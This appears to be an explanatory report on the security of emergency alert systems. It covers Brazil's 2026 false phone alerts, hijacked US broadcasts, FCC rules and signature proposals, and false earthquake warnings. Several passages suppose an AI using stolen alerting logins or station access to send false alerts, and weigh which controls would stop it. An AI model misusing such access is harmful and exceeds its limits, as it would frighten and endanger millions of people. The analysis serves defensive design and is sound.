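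A territorial limit restricts where an alert can go, whoever sends it, so it works in all of these cases. An intruder confined to Pará could still wake some eight million people, however. The limit also has to be enforced outside the software used to send alerts. In the United States, FEMA sets each county's permissions in the federal gateway, so a fault in a county's own alerting software does not by itself let an intruder send alerts to the rest of the country. Brazil could get similar protection if ABR Telecom compared the area of each request with the sender's territory before passing it to the masts. ABR Telecom would need to know which account had made the request and hold its own copy of the permissions.

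Two-person approval would have been less certain to stop the false alerts here than in Hawaii. Whoever sent them could use two accounts from the same state's civil defence, and might have written an alert with one and approved it with the other. The rule would have been stronger if the second approver had to pass a separate login check or worked in a different office. An official who read the message before approving it would have rejected it, because the flood warning consisted of the word "misanthropy". A well-written false alert would be harder to spot, and the approver would need to check whether there was any rain.

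Limits on the number of alerts would have reduced the damage without preventing it. TeleSíntese reports that Brazil sent 1,768 cell-broadcast alerts in the first half of 2026, just under ten a day for the whole country. On the night of 19 June, one account sent eight in about three minutes. Software could easily have flagged that rate as unusual without analysing the text.

Real disasters can also require bursts of alerts. A storm front crossing a state may call for warnings in a dozen towns within a few minutes, and people could die if the platform refused the ninth. Holding the extra alerts for a person to check would be safer than rejecting them. An authority could also require a second approval when an alert covers more than a set number of people. The city of São Paulo has more residents than the whole state of Pará, so even a generous threshold based on the population of the account's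 home state would have caught that alert. But genuine warnings in big cities would also have to wait for the second approval.

News reports attribute the Brazilian alerts to hackers, not to an AI, but an AI with the same logins would have faced the same checks. It could also have worked faster than a person filling in forms. Officials took an hour and 49 minutes after the first alert to shut down the platform, so the number of alerts an AI could send before anyone reacted would depend almost entirely on the limits in the software.

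### Closing the platform

Shutting down the platform at 1:30 a.m. stopped the false alerts, but until it came back on Sunday, its operators could not use it to tell people that Friday's alerts were false or to warn them of a real landslide. Hawaii, by contrast, eventually sent a correction on the same channel that had carried its false missile alert. Wolff spoke to journalists at about 11 a.m. on Saturday, more than nine hours after the shutdown.

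The authority had no way to send an all-clear to people's phones. This mattered little for a message about aliens, but a believable alert could have kept people out of their homes all night, waiting for one. To avoid this, an authority needs to be able to suspend some accounts while keeping others working. If the ministry had been able to lock out the states at 1:30 and leave the national centre connected, the centre could have sent a correction straight away.

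The ministry adopted that arrangement on Sunday 21 June. It announced that the system was working again, but only for Cenad, the national centre for risk and disaster management, "without access for the states". A state that wanted to warn its residents had to ask Cenad to send the alert. Tiago Schnorr, who coordinates monitoring and alerts at the national civil defence, said there was no deadline for reopening because "the important thing is to come back in a secure way".

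Under central release, a second person with a different office and login reads every alert before it goes out. A duty officer in Brasília who received a request from Pará to warn Curitiba would surely have phoned to ask why. Central release also leaves far fewer accounts to protect, but an intruder who obtained one could send alerts anywhere in the country. The ministry reduced this risk by making the platform accessible only from its own internal network.

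Going through Cenad also slowed warnings. A state officer who could previously send a warning as soon as it was ready now had to contact Cenad, explain the danger and wait. No measurement of the delay seems to be public, but it could grow when several states need warnings at once. For example, if one officer at Cenad needed four minutes to check and release each request, the last of five states asking at the same time would wait 20 minutes. Brazil uses the system for flash floods and landslides, in which a 20-minute delay can leave people too little time to get out.

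A national centre could have handled an average of ten alerts a day, but it would also have had to cope with far busier hours during storms. The load was growing quickly, with more than four times as many alerts in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier. Central release made sense while the ministry secured the logins, but making it permanent would have sent nearly every urgent local warning through one centre in the capital.

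### After the incident

The ministry planned to let the states return gradually through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection that admits only approved users to the ministry's internal network, and hoped to have it ready by 25 June. On 26 June, Jornal de Brasília's *Teste confirma funcionamento do Defesa Civil Alerta em todo o país* (2026) reported that a national test had succeeded and that states and municipalities would begin sending alerts through the VPN the following week. If they started on time, central release lasted a little over a week.

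Gabriel describes further plans to change every password, add a verification step to the states' logins and move to a new platform in July with tighter operating controls. The new platform may have come later than planned. In slides from August 2026, the national civil defence secretariat (Secretaria Nacional de Proteção e Defesa Civil, 2026) still lists IDAP as the platform for Defesa Civil Alerta, although the ministry could have kept the name for a new system. The slides include text messages, digital television, radio, WhatsApp and social networks alongside cell broadcast, so controlling each login matters more.

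The published measures deal mostly with who can log in. Less is public about whether the software now enforces territorial limits, even though the secretariat had told the police that the software's failure to enforce them made the incident more serious. If the ministry fixed only the logins, a dishonest agent or a compromised computer inside the VPN could do the same thing again.

Senator Damares Alves sent similar requests to the integration and justice ministers, asking them to account for the government's response. *Requerimento n° 479, de 2026* (Alves, 2026), her request to the integration minister, mentions "thousands" of recipients, while the government spoke of millions. Both requests were in progress on 23 June.

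The criminal case may depend on motive. Governo do Paraná (2026), the state government in Curitiba, pointed to a section of Brazil's anti-terrorism law that carries 12 to 30 years in prison for using a computer to seize control of a means of communication, even temporarily. The Federal Police investigate offences under that law. But the section applies only to people who act out of xenophobia or prejudice over race, colour, ethnicity or religion, and who mean to spread terror. Contempt for the whole human species may not count as such prejudice.

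### An alarm with nothing to obey

The Brazilian alerts show how far an intruder can reach, but they provide very little evidence of how many people would obey. They didn't tell anyone to leave home, take shelter or do anything else, so there was no response rate to measure, even among recipients who trusted the government completely.

The hour would also make any comparison difficult, because most of the alerts arrived after one in the morning in São Paulo and Brasília, when many people were asleep. Some would have woken and checked the news or messaged a relative, which is milling, and this time the response went no further. If the alerts had contained a plausible danger and an instruction, the behaviour seen in Ukraine and on the Washington coast suggests that some people would have acted before finding out that the alerts were false, but no one can work out how many from the events of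 that night.

The incident may have a lasting effect on how people respond to genuine warnings. José Milagre, a cybersecurity specialist quoted by Moraes, feared that people who lost confidence in the alerts would ignore real ones. Most of the Israelis surveyed forgave an unintentional error in their earthquake system, but Brazilians learned that a stranger could apparently use the official alarm, so they have a sensible reason to look for confirmation before acting on the next alert.

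## Proving who sent an alert: American broadcast hijackings and the 2026 federal rules

Brazil's false alerts began on the platform where officials write warnings. In the United States, intruders have more often broken in at the radio and television stations that pass alerts to the public. A false alert that starts at a station does not pass through the federal gateway, so FEMA's checks on the sender do not apply. In June 2026 the FCC ordered stations to secure their equipment and proposed that they stop airing internet-delivered alerts that carry no proof of their origin.

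### Hijacked stations and sirens

In February 2013, television viewers in several states saw an emergency alert announcing that the dead were rising from their graves and attacking the living. FCC chairman Brendan Carr blamed intruders who had gained access to stations' alerting equipment (*Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr*, 2026). FEMA said that nobody had breached IPAWS (TV Technology, *FEMA Says IPAWS Not Breached in EAS Hack*). In Utah, a radio group's engineer kept the message off the main AM and FM signals, but a secondary digital channel carried it automatically.

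On the night of 7 April 2017, an intruder set off all 156 outdoor warning sirens in Dallas, Texas. They sounded on and off for about an hour and a half, until staff shut the whole system down. The city's 911 centre took more than 4,000 calls, some from people asking whether the country was under attack. At one point callers, including anyone with a real emergency, waited about six minutes for an answer.

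Intruders took over several radio stations in 2025. According to the FCC, they broadcast emergency alert tones, a song containing racial slurs, and promotional material. The stations affected that November included a sports station in Houston and a public radio station in Richmond, Virginia. The FCC urged broadcasters that month to secure their systems, but successful attacks continued into 2026.

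Like the Brazilian alerts, these incidents are poor evidence of how many people would obey, because hardly any combined a believable danger with an instruction. A more plausible false alert, about a "radiological hazard", once reached cable subscribers in Jefferson County, Washington, but nobody seems to have measured how they responded.

A hijacked station can also affect people who are not listening to it, because some kinds of station could pass a false alert along the daisy chain. A station with a few hundred listeners may therefore need the same protection as a large one.

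### Three duties for stations

On 25 June 2026 the FCC adopted order FCC 26-38, which set the first mandatory cybersecurity standards for EAS (Coats, 2026, *After Cyber Attacks, FCC Mandates EAS Security for Radio*). The order applies to radio and television stations and to cable and satellite companies.

Stations' first duty is to change any default password before they use the equipment to broadcast, and to change a password again if they believe someone has learned it. A password must have at least 15 characters, contain no dictionary words and not be used for anything else. Stations may use another secure login method instead, such as a one-time code. These precautions are basic, but a broadcasters' trade group had admitted to the FCC that many stations had never changed the default password.

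Stations must also test and install security updates promptly. In the 2023 nationwide test, about 23% of alerting units were running outdated software or were models that no longer received regular updates. The new requirement should fix the outdated software, but it does much less for the unsupported models.

The third duty is to use a firewall or a separate network so that only authorised people and devices can manage the equipment remotely. In 2022, REC Networks, which works with small broadcasters, told the FCC that it could reach the login screens of alerting devices on 730 servers over the public internet.

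All three duties would hinder an AI intruder as much as a human one. They would not restrain an AI tool that a station installed to manage its equipment, because the station would have given it a password and access behind the firewall.

The rules took effect on 29 September 2026 (Federal Register, 2026). Six days earlier, *FCC Answers FAQ On EAS Cybersecurity Changes* (Hormell, 2026) reported that new FCC guidance had narrowed the range of equipment the password rule covers. The FCC had argued in the order that protecting only the alerting devices would not be enough, since other equipment in the broadcast chain can also put a false alert on air. A narrower password rule will make stations depend more on the other two duties.

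### The cost, and the plan the FCC dropped

The FCC estimated that the three duties would cost no more than $26 million a year:

25,800 participants × 10 hours × $65 an hour × 1.07 for wage growth × 1.46 for benefits ≈ $26.2 million

That comes to about $1,000 per participant. The FCC thinks the true cost will be lower, because many stations already take these precautions. But the calculation includes only staff time, and a small station without a technician may have to pay a contractor to set up its firewall.

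The benefits are harder to estimate. The FCC calculated that the rules would pay for themselves if they prevented a disruption worth 0.00009% of the American economy, but it did not estimate how many false alerts they would prevent.

In the same order, the FCC dropped a broader plan it had proposed in 2022. The plan would have required stations and phone carriers to write cybersecurity risk plans and certify every year that they had them, and required stations to report break-ins. The FCC first estimated that the risk plans would cost $21 million a year. National Public Radio said the real cost would be at least ten times higher, and a television trade group estimated $10,000 for a station's first assessment and about $2,000 for each yearly review. At $2,000 each, the reviews alone would cost 25,800 participants about $52 million a year. The FCC concluded that the costs outweighed the security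 benefits.

The FCC kept three of the six basic precautions in the 2022 plan. The three it dropped were replacing equipment that manufacturers no longer support, erasing user data from old devices, and requiring a second check at login where applicable. Brazil now requires that second check.

The FCC dropped the reporting requirement because the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, was preparing a similar one. Without yearly certificates or reports of break-ins, the FCC will often not learn that a station has ignored the rules until a false alert has gone out. One radio engineer told the FCC that station owners were either unaware of the risks or "gambling" that it would never enforce its rules. The National Association of Broadcasters would have preferred the FCC to contact stations with outdated equipment and help them. The FCC replied that it had sent warnings in 2020, 2022 and 2025 and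 the attacks had continued, which is a good reason to think advice alone was not working.

### How a digital signature works

Passwords and firewalls keep intruders out of a station's equipment. They do not help a station decide whether an alert that arrives over the internet is genuine. For that it needs a digital signature, which works as follows when IPAWS sends a flood warning:

1. Software at the gateway puts the warning through a hash function, a calculation that turns text of any length into a number of fixed size. Changing a single word of the warning changes the number, which engineers call a fingerprint.
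2. The software combines the fingerprint with a private key, a secret number that only the gateway holds. The result is the signature.
3. The gateway sends the warning and the signature together.
4. Equipment at the station calculates its own fingerprint from the warning it received.
5. The equipment uses the gateway's public key, which is not secret, to recover the original fingerprint from the signature. If the two fingerprints match, the warning came from the holder of the private key and nobody has altered it.

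In RSA, a widely used signature method, the calculation for a fingerprint *h* and a signature *s* is:

s = hᵈ mod n  (signing, with the private key *d*)

h = sᵉ mod n  (checking, with the public numbers *e* and *n*)

Here "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by *n*. For example, let *n* be 33, *d* be 7 and *e* be 3, and suppose the warning's fingerprint is 4. The gateway calculates 4⁷ = 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 33, so the signature is 16. The station calculates 16³ = 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4, and the fingerprints match. If someone had changed the warning on the way and its fingerprint had become 5, the fingerprints would not match. Anyone could work out the private key in this example, because 33 is easy to factor into 3 × 11. A 2,048-bit key uses a number more than 600 digits long, which is far too large to factor with today's methods.

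The station also has to know that the public key belongs to the gateway. It relies on a digital certificate, a file in which a trusted body confirms who owns a key. IPAWS holds the public keys of all the authorities that use it. It checks each county's signature and then signs the alert with its own key, so a station needs only the gateway's certificate to check an alert from any county. The station relies on IPAWS to have checked the county's identity.

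### Alerts with no signature

Since 2018 the FCC has required stations to reject a CAP alert with an invalid signature, but it still allows them to air one with no signature. The FCC left this gap on purpose, because many state and local authorities did not yet use IPAWS or sign their alerts, and a stricter rule would have blocked genuine warnings. It now believes most authorities sign their alerts, so it has proposed that stations reject unsigned CAP alerts too.

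A stricter rule could still block a genuine alert because of an expired certificate or an error in a station's equipment. In the nationwide test of October 2023, which provides the best evidence on this risk, 23 of 20,682 participants (about one in 900) reported a problem with the alert's signature. Ordinary equipment trouble seems to be much more common. In the 2021 test, 565 of 19,174 participants (about one in 34) reported problems retransmitting the alert.

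The 2023 result is reassuring about alerts sent through IPAWS. It is weaker evidence about states that also run their own CAP systems. Some of those systems may not support signatures, and the FCC has asked how long states would need to add them. The test was also planned weeks ahead, whereas a hurricane may cut a station's internet connection just when it needs a new certificate. The test on 17 November 2026, the first since 2023 (Langan, 2026, *Nationwide Emergency Alert System Test Set for November*), should provide newer figures, though the FCC's report on the 2023 test did not come out until the following year.

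The FCC's *Wireless Emergency Alerts; the Emergency Alert System* (2026) set deadlines of 31 August 2026 for public comments on the proposal and 29 September for replies to those comments. The proposal has no force unless the FCC adopts it in a final order, and until then a station may still air an unsigned CAP alert.

Mandatory signatures would not have prevented the American hijackings. In 2013 the false alert started inside the stations' equipment, and in 2025 the intruders put sound directly into the broadcasts, so stations had no incoming CAP alert to check in either case. The three duties already in force address those incidents. The signature proposal addresses false alerts that arrive over the internet from outside the station, including those from an AI without a valid key.

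### Why older alerts are harder to sign

CAP alerts travel over the internet as data, with plenty of room for a signature, but the alerts that stations pick up from one another travel as sound. One station's equipment encodes the type of emergency, the area and the expiry time as a burst of tones, and the next station's equipment decodes them. In 2018 an FCC advisory panel calculated that a 2,048-bit signature, sent twice with these codes, would add 8.6 seconds to an alert.

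The delay would probably grow as the alert passed from station to station. Suppose an alert goes through three stations, and each one has to add its own signature and send it twice before the next station can act:

3 × 8.6 seconds = 25.8 seconds

Listeners to the first station would hear the alert 8.6 seconds late, and listeners to the third almost 26 seconds late. The delay would rarely matter for a river flood that takes hours to arrive, but it could matter to someone in the path of a tornado. The FCC has asked whether a signature could replace part of the attention signal, the two-tone sound that takes up 8 to 25 seconds of each alert. This might avoid much of the delay, but older radios that rely on the existing sounds might not respond correctly.

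The FCC has also asked about signatures designed to withstand future quantum computers. These would take even longer to send. ML-DSA, one of the American standards for them, produces signatures at least nine times as long as a 2,048-bit signature. At the same transmission speed, sending an ML-DSA signature twice would take about 80 seconds at every station.

Managing the keys would also be difficult. Sage, which makes alerting equipment, says every station and every authority would need its own certificate. Certificates typically last a year, and stations need the internet to fetch new ones. But the FCC has kept the daisy chain largely because it works when the internet is down. If stations refused any alert they could not verify, a long internet outage could stop the daisy chain from working. The FCC has asked whether only a few organisations in each state should be able to sign these alerts,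 which would require fewer certificates but also leave fewer stations able to start an alert.

The FCC has asked whether someone could still tamper with a signed alert's spoken message if the signature covered only the codes. It has also asked whether the National Weather Service, which issues the vast majority of EAS alerts, could sign the ones it sends by weather radio. Because of these difficulties, the FCC has so far only asked for comments on signing alerts in the older format, though it has made a definite proposal for CAP.

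Another part of the proposal could make signing cheaper. The FCC wants to let stations use certified software instead of a dedicated box to handle EAS alerts, and has asked whether developers could add signatures to the older alerts at the same time. Digital Alert Systems, which makes the boxes, warns that software is more exposed to attack. Sage, which has stopped making new ones, says the risks are much like those of any other computer at a station. The software would have to run on site, not entirely in the cloud, mainly so that alerts still work when internet links fail.

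### Why the order left out phone alerts

The duties in the order do not apply to WEA, the phone alert system. A 2016 report to the FCC identified several ways an attacker might block, change or imitate phone alerts, but the FCC knew of no successful attempt. The wireless industry said further requirements were unnecessary, and the FCC agreed that voluntary good practice was enough for now.

Some of the authorities that send alerts had asked for more. In comments filed in September 2025, Washington State's emergency management division called for authentication all the way from the official to the phone, so that people receive exactly what the official sent. New York State's emergency agency suggested additional login checks, round-the-clock monitoring and regular audits. Sonoma County in California also wanted stronger authentication. The FCC replied that none of them had adequately explained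 why the benefits would outweigh the costs.

The FCC had good reason to start with broadcasters, because intruders were attacking them repeatedly. The lack of reported attacks on phone alerts is weaker evidence that the phone system is safe. Nobody had reported a successful nationwide attack on Brazil's phone alerts either, until one happened six days before the FCC adopted its order. A similar intrusion in the United States would involve a county's login to IPAWS, which FEMA runs and the FCC's order does not cover. Extending the three duties to phone carriers would not have protected against it.

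### Why a phone cannot check who sent a warning

Proof of who sent an alert is lost before it reaches the public, because the cell tower broadcasts the warning without a signature that phones can verify. *From Spoofing to Trust* (Abou Hasna, Chendeb and El Falou, 2026) explains that international standards require phones to be able to receive warnings without a valid subscription or prior authentication. The standards do this so that a tsunami warning, for example, also reaches tourists and people whose phone contracts have lapsed.

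The disadvantage is that a phone will display a warning from an imitation mast, as researchers have confirmed in laboratories. The false alert would reach only phones within range of that mast, so far fewer people would receive it than in Brazil. The FCC considered requiring carriers to guard against this but decided not to, because nobody who commented on its 2022 plan supported such a rule. It encouraged 3GPP, the international body that writes mobile phone standards, to turn the possible solutions in its 2023 study into practical recommendations.

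### Signed broadcasts

One group of solutions would have masts sign the basic information that phones read when they choose a mast. *Securing 5G Bootstrapping* (2025) proposes that the carrier's core network give each mast a private key. The mast would sign its broadcasts, and a phone would connect only after checking the signature. A phone that rejected an imitation mast this way should not display that mast's warnings.

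Checking a full signature on every broadcast takes time and computing power. *TESLA-for-5G* (Song, Reiter and Kwon, 2026) reduces the work by combining a signature with an older method called TESLA. When a phone first arrives, the mast proves its identity with a signature. The mast then attaches to each later broadcast a short code made with a secret key, which it publishes a little later. The phone stores the broadcast until the key arrives, then checks the code. By the time an imitator can learn the key, phones no longer accept new broadcasts that use it. The researchers verified the design with a formal security proof and ran it on open-source 5G software.

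Their design also avoids distributing certificates for every mast, because a phone can check the signature using the mast's identity and some numbers that apply to the whole network. Phones still need to get those numbers from a source they trust, which is hardest to arrange for travellers. *You have been warned* (2022) explains that a roaming phone gets its warnings from the operator in the country it is visiting and has to meet that country's requirements. A Brazilian phone in Texas would need trustworthy keys for an American network it might never have used. Carriers in different countries would have to agree on how to exchange keys and replace any that leaked.

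Another problem is that many old phones would never receive the software needed to check a signature. Masts could keep serving them, but their owners would gain no protection. In places where masts did not yet sign anything, newer phones could miss genuine warnings if they rejected every unsigned mast, but accepting unsigned masts would leave them open to imitation ones. A phone could display an unsigned warning labelled as unverified, but some people would lose time looking for confirmation of a real danger.

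### Comparing neighbouring masts

A phone could also check a warning without a signature. Genuine alerts usually come from several masts at once, often belonging to different carriers, whereas a false one would often come from a single imitation mast. Abou Hasna and colleagues designed a phone that stores the warning, listens briefly to neighbouring masts and compares fingerprints of their broadcasts. If enough masts carry the same warning, the phone marks it as verified. The phone does not need to connect to those masts or subscribe to their operators, and carriers would not have to change anything.

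The researchers tested the check on a software phone in a laboratory, because manufacturers restrict access to the relevant parts of commercial phones. It worked as intended, but they did not publish an error rate for ordinary streets. In tests with no neighbouring masts, the phone marked every warning as unverified, so a hiker in a remote valley with one mast could see a genuine fire warning marked that way. Phone makers would also have to build in the check, so most old phones would never have it.

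American networks would cause further problems. According to the FCC, one major carrier repeats each alert every minute while it is in force, some broadcast it only once, and others repeat it a few times at longer intervals. A phone that began listening 20 seconds after a genuine alert might pick up nothing from its neighbours. Carriers also give the same alert different identification numbers, so the fingerprints might not match if the phone used those numbers to calculate them.

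Two other FCC proposals, made for different reasons, would help with this. The FCC has suggested that every carrier repeat alerts at least once a minute, so that people entering a danger area receive them, and that each alert have the same identification number on all networks, so that phones can recognise duplicates. A phone that listened for a minute would then be much more likely to find a match. A minute is a long time to delay a tornado warning, so the phone would have to display the warning at once and add the result of the check afterwards.

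Signed broadcasts and comparisons between masts both detect imitation masts, but neither would stop an alert from a stolen account like those in Brazil. Verification might even help an AI that sent a false alert this way, because phones would mark the alert as verified, and people who would otherwise have looked for confirmation might take that as proof that the danger was real.

### A valid code word, 1971

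On Saturday 20 February 1971, an employee at the national civil defence warning centre in Colorado meant to send radio and television stations a routine test but sent the wrong tape. It announced a national emergency and told stations to interrupt their programmes. Stations checked such messages against a secret list of code words, and the tape carried the correct word for that day.

Like a modern signature, the code word proved that the message came from the warning centre, but there was no emergency. Officials then tried to cancel the alert with messages that lacked the correct code word, and took about 40 minutes to send one that included it. Until then, careful station staff had no authenticated reason to believe the cancellations, even though they were true.

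Many stations never aired the alert. Some staff did not notice it, and others doubted it because it had arrived at the usual time for a test and the news agencies were reporting nothing unusual. Most stations now relay alerts automatically within seconds, as they did in Hawaii in 2018, so their staff no longer have a chance to stop a false one.

The trouble with the 1971 cancellations could recur if the FCC makes signatures compulsory. If an AI gained access to a county's alerting account and sent a false evacuation order, FEMA could revoke the county's certificate to prevent a second one. But the county couldn't then sign a correction, and stations would have to reject an unsigned one. Another authority, such as the state, would have to send the correction, using its own certificate and permission to alert the same area. If the county and that authority had agreed on this beforehand, the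 correction could go out within minutes after FEMA revoked the certificate.

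## Alerts sent without a person: earthquake early warning

A second officer would probably have stopped Hawaii's false missile alert. But earthquake warnings go out without anyone's approval, because the shaking would arrive before a person could finish reading a draft. Software detects the earthquake and alerts the public within seconds. Several countries have used such systems for years, so there is a record of how often automatic alerts go wrong and how much harm they do.

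### Outrunning the shaking

An earthquake sends out two kinds of wave at once. P waves travel at about 7 kilometres a second and do little damage. S waves, which cause most of the strong shaking, travel at about 4. Sensors near the source detect the P waves, and software uses them to estimate where the earthquake began, how large it is and which areas will shake. The alert then travels over the phone network, much faster than either wave. For a person *d* kilometres from the source, the warning time in seconds is roughly:

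warning time = d/4 − t

Here *t* is the time from the start of the earthquake until the phone sounds, assumed to be 10 seconds, with 5 for detection and 5 for delivery. The last column adds 30 seconds for a duty officer to approve the alert.

| Distance from source | Strong shaking arrives after | Warning, automatic | Warning, with approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km | 7.5 seconds | None | None |
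| 100 km | 25 seconds | 15 seconds | None |
| 200 km | 50 seconds | 40 seconds | 10 seconds |

Even an automatic alert comes too late for people within 40 kilometres of the epicentre. If a person had to approve the alert first, it would come too late for people within 160 kilometres, including many of those who need it most.

ShakeAlert, the US Geological Survey (USGS) system, detects earthquakes with dedicated seismometers. People in California, Oregon and Washington receive its alerts through WEA, their phones' operating systems and an app called MyShake. Google, rather than an alerting authority, sends the warnings from Android Earthquake Alerts, which uses the phones themselves as detectors. According to Harvard EPS (2026), it reads the sensors that detect when a screen rotates and compares the signals from many phones at once. *What to know about earthquake early warning systems* (Boone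 and Rodriguez, 2026) explains that it can therefore work in countries with no warning system of their own, such as Venezuela.

### How well the systems perform

*Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google's system detected an average of 312 earthquakes a month over three years and sent alerts in 98 countries. In a magnitude 6.2 earthquake in Türkiye in 2025, the system detected the earthquake in 5.31 seconds and alerted more than 16 million users, according to *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2026). The median warning was 56 seconds before weak shaking, and people near the source had less time.

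Many alerts come too late to be useful. In a Google survey of more than 1.5 million users, 36% received the alert before they noticed any shaking, 28% during it and 23% afterwards, according to Scimex's *Android's quake detection provides early warning for a third of users*.

Underestimating a large earthquake is the more dangerous error. In February 2023, a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck Türkiye, where more than 50,000 people died. Google's software estimated its magnitude at below 5. Google later acknowledged that the system had sent only 469 alerts of the most urgent kind, when about 10 million people could have received one.

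Missing an earthquake does far more harm than sending an unnecessary alert, so operators have good reason to set low thresholds. MyShake alerts people to earthquakes of magnitude 4.5 or higher if they can expect even "weak" shaking, according to the State of California's *Get Alerts*. The system was therefore working as intended in June 2026, when a magnitude 5.6 earthquake in Mendocino County set off phones as far away as Oakland, where people felt little (ABC7 San Francisco, *Why Bay Area residents received alerts for Mendocino quake*, 2026).

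This also makes accuracy figures hard to interpret. A news video on Dailymotion reports more than 170 accurate ShakeAlert alerts since 2019, while *The Government's Earthquake Warning System Has a 30% Accuracy Rate* (Phelan, 2026) puts the rate at 30%. The 30% probably reflects errors about how strongly each place would shake. It can't mean that most alerts were for earthquakes that didn't happen, because ShakeAlert's operations lead, Robert de Groot, told KQED that the system sent its first wholly false alert only in December 2025.

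The Japan Meteorological Agency issued 101 public earthquake warnings from 2019 to 2024, as well as 5,329 lower-level forecasts, which factories use to stop machinery. In 2024, 78.8% of its local forecasts were within one step of the observed shaking on Japan's intensity scale, which the agency counts as close enough, according to Noguchi in *2024年の緊急地震速報の発表状況*. That June, the software briefly put a magnitude 6.0 earthquake in the wrong place, so it mistook the large S waves for P waves and calculated a magnitude of 7.4. The resulting warning covered much of Japan's main island.

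Waiting a little longer can prevent such errors. In August 2026 a private laboratory in Sichuan, China, alerted its users to a magnitude 7.7 earthquake that was really a 4.7. Global Times' *False alarm* (2026) gives the laboratory's estimates second by second: 7.7 at five seconds, 6.4 at six and 3.7 at seven. Waiting two more seconds would have prevented the scare, but in a real magnitude 7.7 earthquake the same delay would have left people in a ring 8 kilometres wide with no warning.

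### Five sensors and no earthquake

At 8:06 a.m. on 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert reported a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened. Phones in the San Francisco Bay Area, about 180 miles away, displayed the instruction "DROP! COVER! HOLD ON!", according to Reuters.

California lawmakers demanded an explanation, Graff reported in *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent* (2025), and USGS published one in January. *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (USGS, 2026) attributes the alert to false readings from five seismometers. Faulty communications between Reno and the processing centres corrupted the data from three of them. A fourth had malfunctioned, and a fifth, in a town, had picked up local noise. ShakeAlert had safeguards against such signals, but they "proved insufficient".

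Three of the five sensors shared one fault, so a false alert required only three things to go wrong at once, and noise at an urban station is common. Extra sensors, like extra approvers, help only if they can fail separately. The software could count stations on the same communications link as one station, or check whether phones in Carson City had moved. Either change might delay the alert by a few seconds in a real earthquake.

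Accounts differ on how quickly the USGS corrected the alert. Fang (2025), in *USGS says alerts for magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada*, reports that the agency cancelled it after several minutes, while FOX Weather's *USGS says Nevada magnitude 5.9 earthquake didn't happen* gives roughly an hour. They may be describing different steps, since the agency removed the earthquake from its website within moments and also posted a denial on X. Neither the removal nor the post would have reached someone who had seen only the phone alert. But S waves from Carson City would have taken little more than a minute to reach San Francisco, so the lack of shaking soon gave people there evidence that the alert was wrong.

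Google's system had a similar failure in Brazil in the early hours of 14 February 2025, when it woke people in São Paulo and Rio de Janeiro with an alert for an offshore earthquake that had not happened. Google apologised and switched the system off in Brazil, where the loss is small because strong earthquakes are rare. The system compares thousands of phones, which guards well against one faulty phone but not against something that shakes them all. Google had traced earlier false alerts to thunderstorms and to a mass notification that made many phones vibrate together.

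### Magnitude 9.9

Japan's most conspicuous error came on 16 October 2026, when the Japan Meteorological Agency warned a wide area, from the north of the country to its centre, of shaking up to 7, the top of its intensity scale. The software had estimated a magnitude of 9.9, larger than any earthquake ever recorded. The real earthquake had a magnitude of 6.9 and struck near Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula, and the strongest shaking in Japan was 1 on the intensity scale, according to Xinhua's *Japan weather agency apologizes for mistakenly issuing "9.9-magnitude" earthquake warning* (2026). CNA's *Japan retracts mistaken magnitude 9.9 quake alert* (2026) reports that the alert sounded on millions of phones and disrupted trains.

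Officials ruled out a cyberattack. According to TECH+'s *気象厅、取り消した緊急地震速報(警報)の理由を第2報で説明* (2026), the software applied a formula meant for earthquakes near Japan to a very distant one, then predicted the shaking as if the source were somewhere else. News On Japan's *Japan Meteorological Agency Fixes System After False M9.9 Earthquake Alert* reports that the agency found a programming defect that allowed the two calculations to use different locations. The agency also found that someone updating the system had mistakenly let it include distant earthquakes that it should have excluded. Although no person had to approve the alert, human error still affected the system through a mistake made during maintenance, before there was an alert to check.

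Two earlier false forecasts had been warning signs. On 8 June, waves from a magnitude 8.2 earthquake near the Philippines caused the software to forecast a nonexistent earthquake in northern Japan, according to *配信資料に関するお知らせ* (2026), a Japan Meteorological Agency notice to users of its data. Ten years earlier, a power fault at a single station had produced a forecast of top-level shaking over a wide area. The agency promised in *緊急地震速報（予報）の誤情報の発表への対処策について* (2016) to cap magnitudes at what seismologists consider possible, but the cap was either set above 9.9 or did not work.

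The agency cancelled the warning after eight minutes, the first time it had withdrawn a public one, according to Metropolis Japan's *Japan 9.9 Earthquake Alert Retracted After System Error* (2026). *"열도 붕괴 수준" 日 '9.9 초대형 강진' 경보에 '혼비백산'…8분만에 취소* (Kim, 2026) reports that so many people went online in those eight minutes that posts on X stopped loading and Yahoo's search became unreachable. Milling on that scale prevents people from getting the confirmation they are looking for. The cancellation went out through the same alert channel, and some people complained that it should have been silent, but anyone still sheltering away from their phone's screen would have missed a silent one.

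### A missile warning in the Emirates

On Friday 26 June 2026, phones in Abu Dhabi and Dubai showed a missile warning telling people to seek shelter and avoid open areas. An all-clear followed within minutes, and then a message asking people to disregard the original alert (Mishra, 2026, *UAE Says Technical Glitch Triggered False Missile Warning, Apologises For Emergency Alert*). The emergency authority blamed a technical fault in the warning system and apologised (Lacsina, *False emergency alerts in UAE traced to technical malfunction*).

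"Technical fault" could describe a bad sensor reading, a test message sent by mistake or an error in the sending software. In their statement, Emirati officials did not say which it was, or whether a person normally approves these alerts. Outsiders therefore can't judge from it which safeguard failed, as they can from the USGS explanation of the Nevada alert.

The correction was much faster than Hawaii's 38 minutes, perhaps because a system for missile attacks needs an all-clear ready anyway. But an ordinary all-clear implies that a real danger has passed, so the Emirates needed another message to say that the warning was wrong. The false alert had come through an official channel, and the authority still urged people to rely on official channels.

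### Why false earthquake alerts do little harm

People in Nevada and Japan received an official instruction to protect themselves from an earthquake that posed no danger to them, and the reported consequences were mostly alarm, late trains and busy phone lines. The wording of the alerts partly explains why the consequences were not worse. ShakeAlert's software determines whether and where to send an alert, but it cannot write a new instruction. An AI that gained control of such a system could reach millions of people, but with a fixed message it could only tell them to drop, cover and hold on.

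That action is also brief, so someone who gets under a table because of a false alert loses only a minute. The consequences are more serious for a surgeon, a driver who brakes suddenly or an older person who falls, and an alert to millions of people will reach some of each. People usually discover that an alert was false before the operator can correct it, because the predicted shaking doesn't come.

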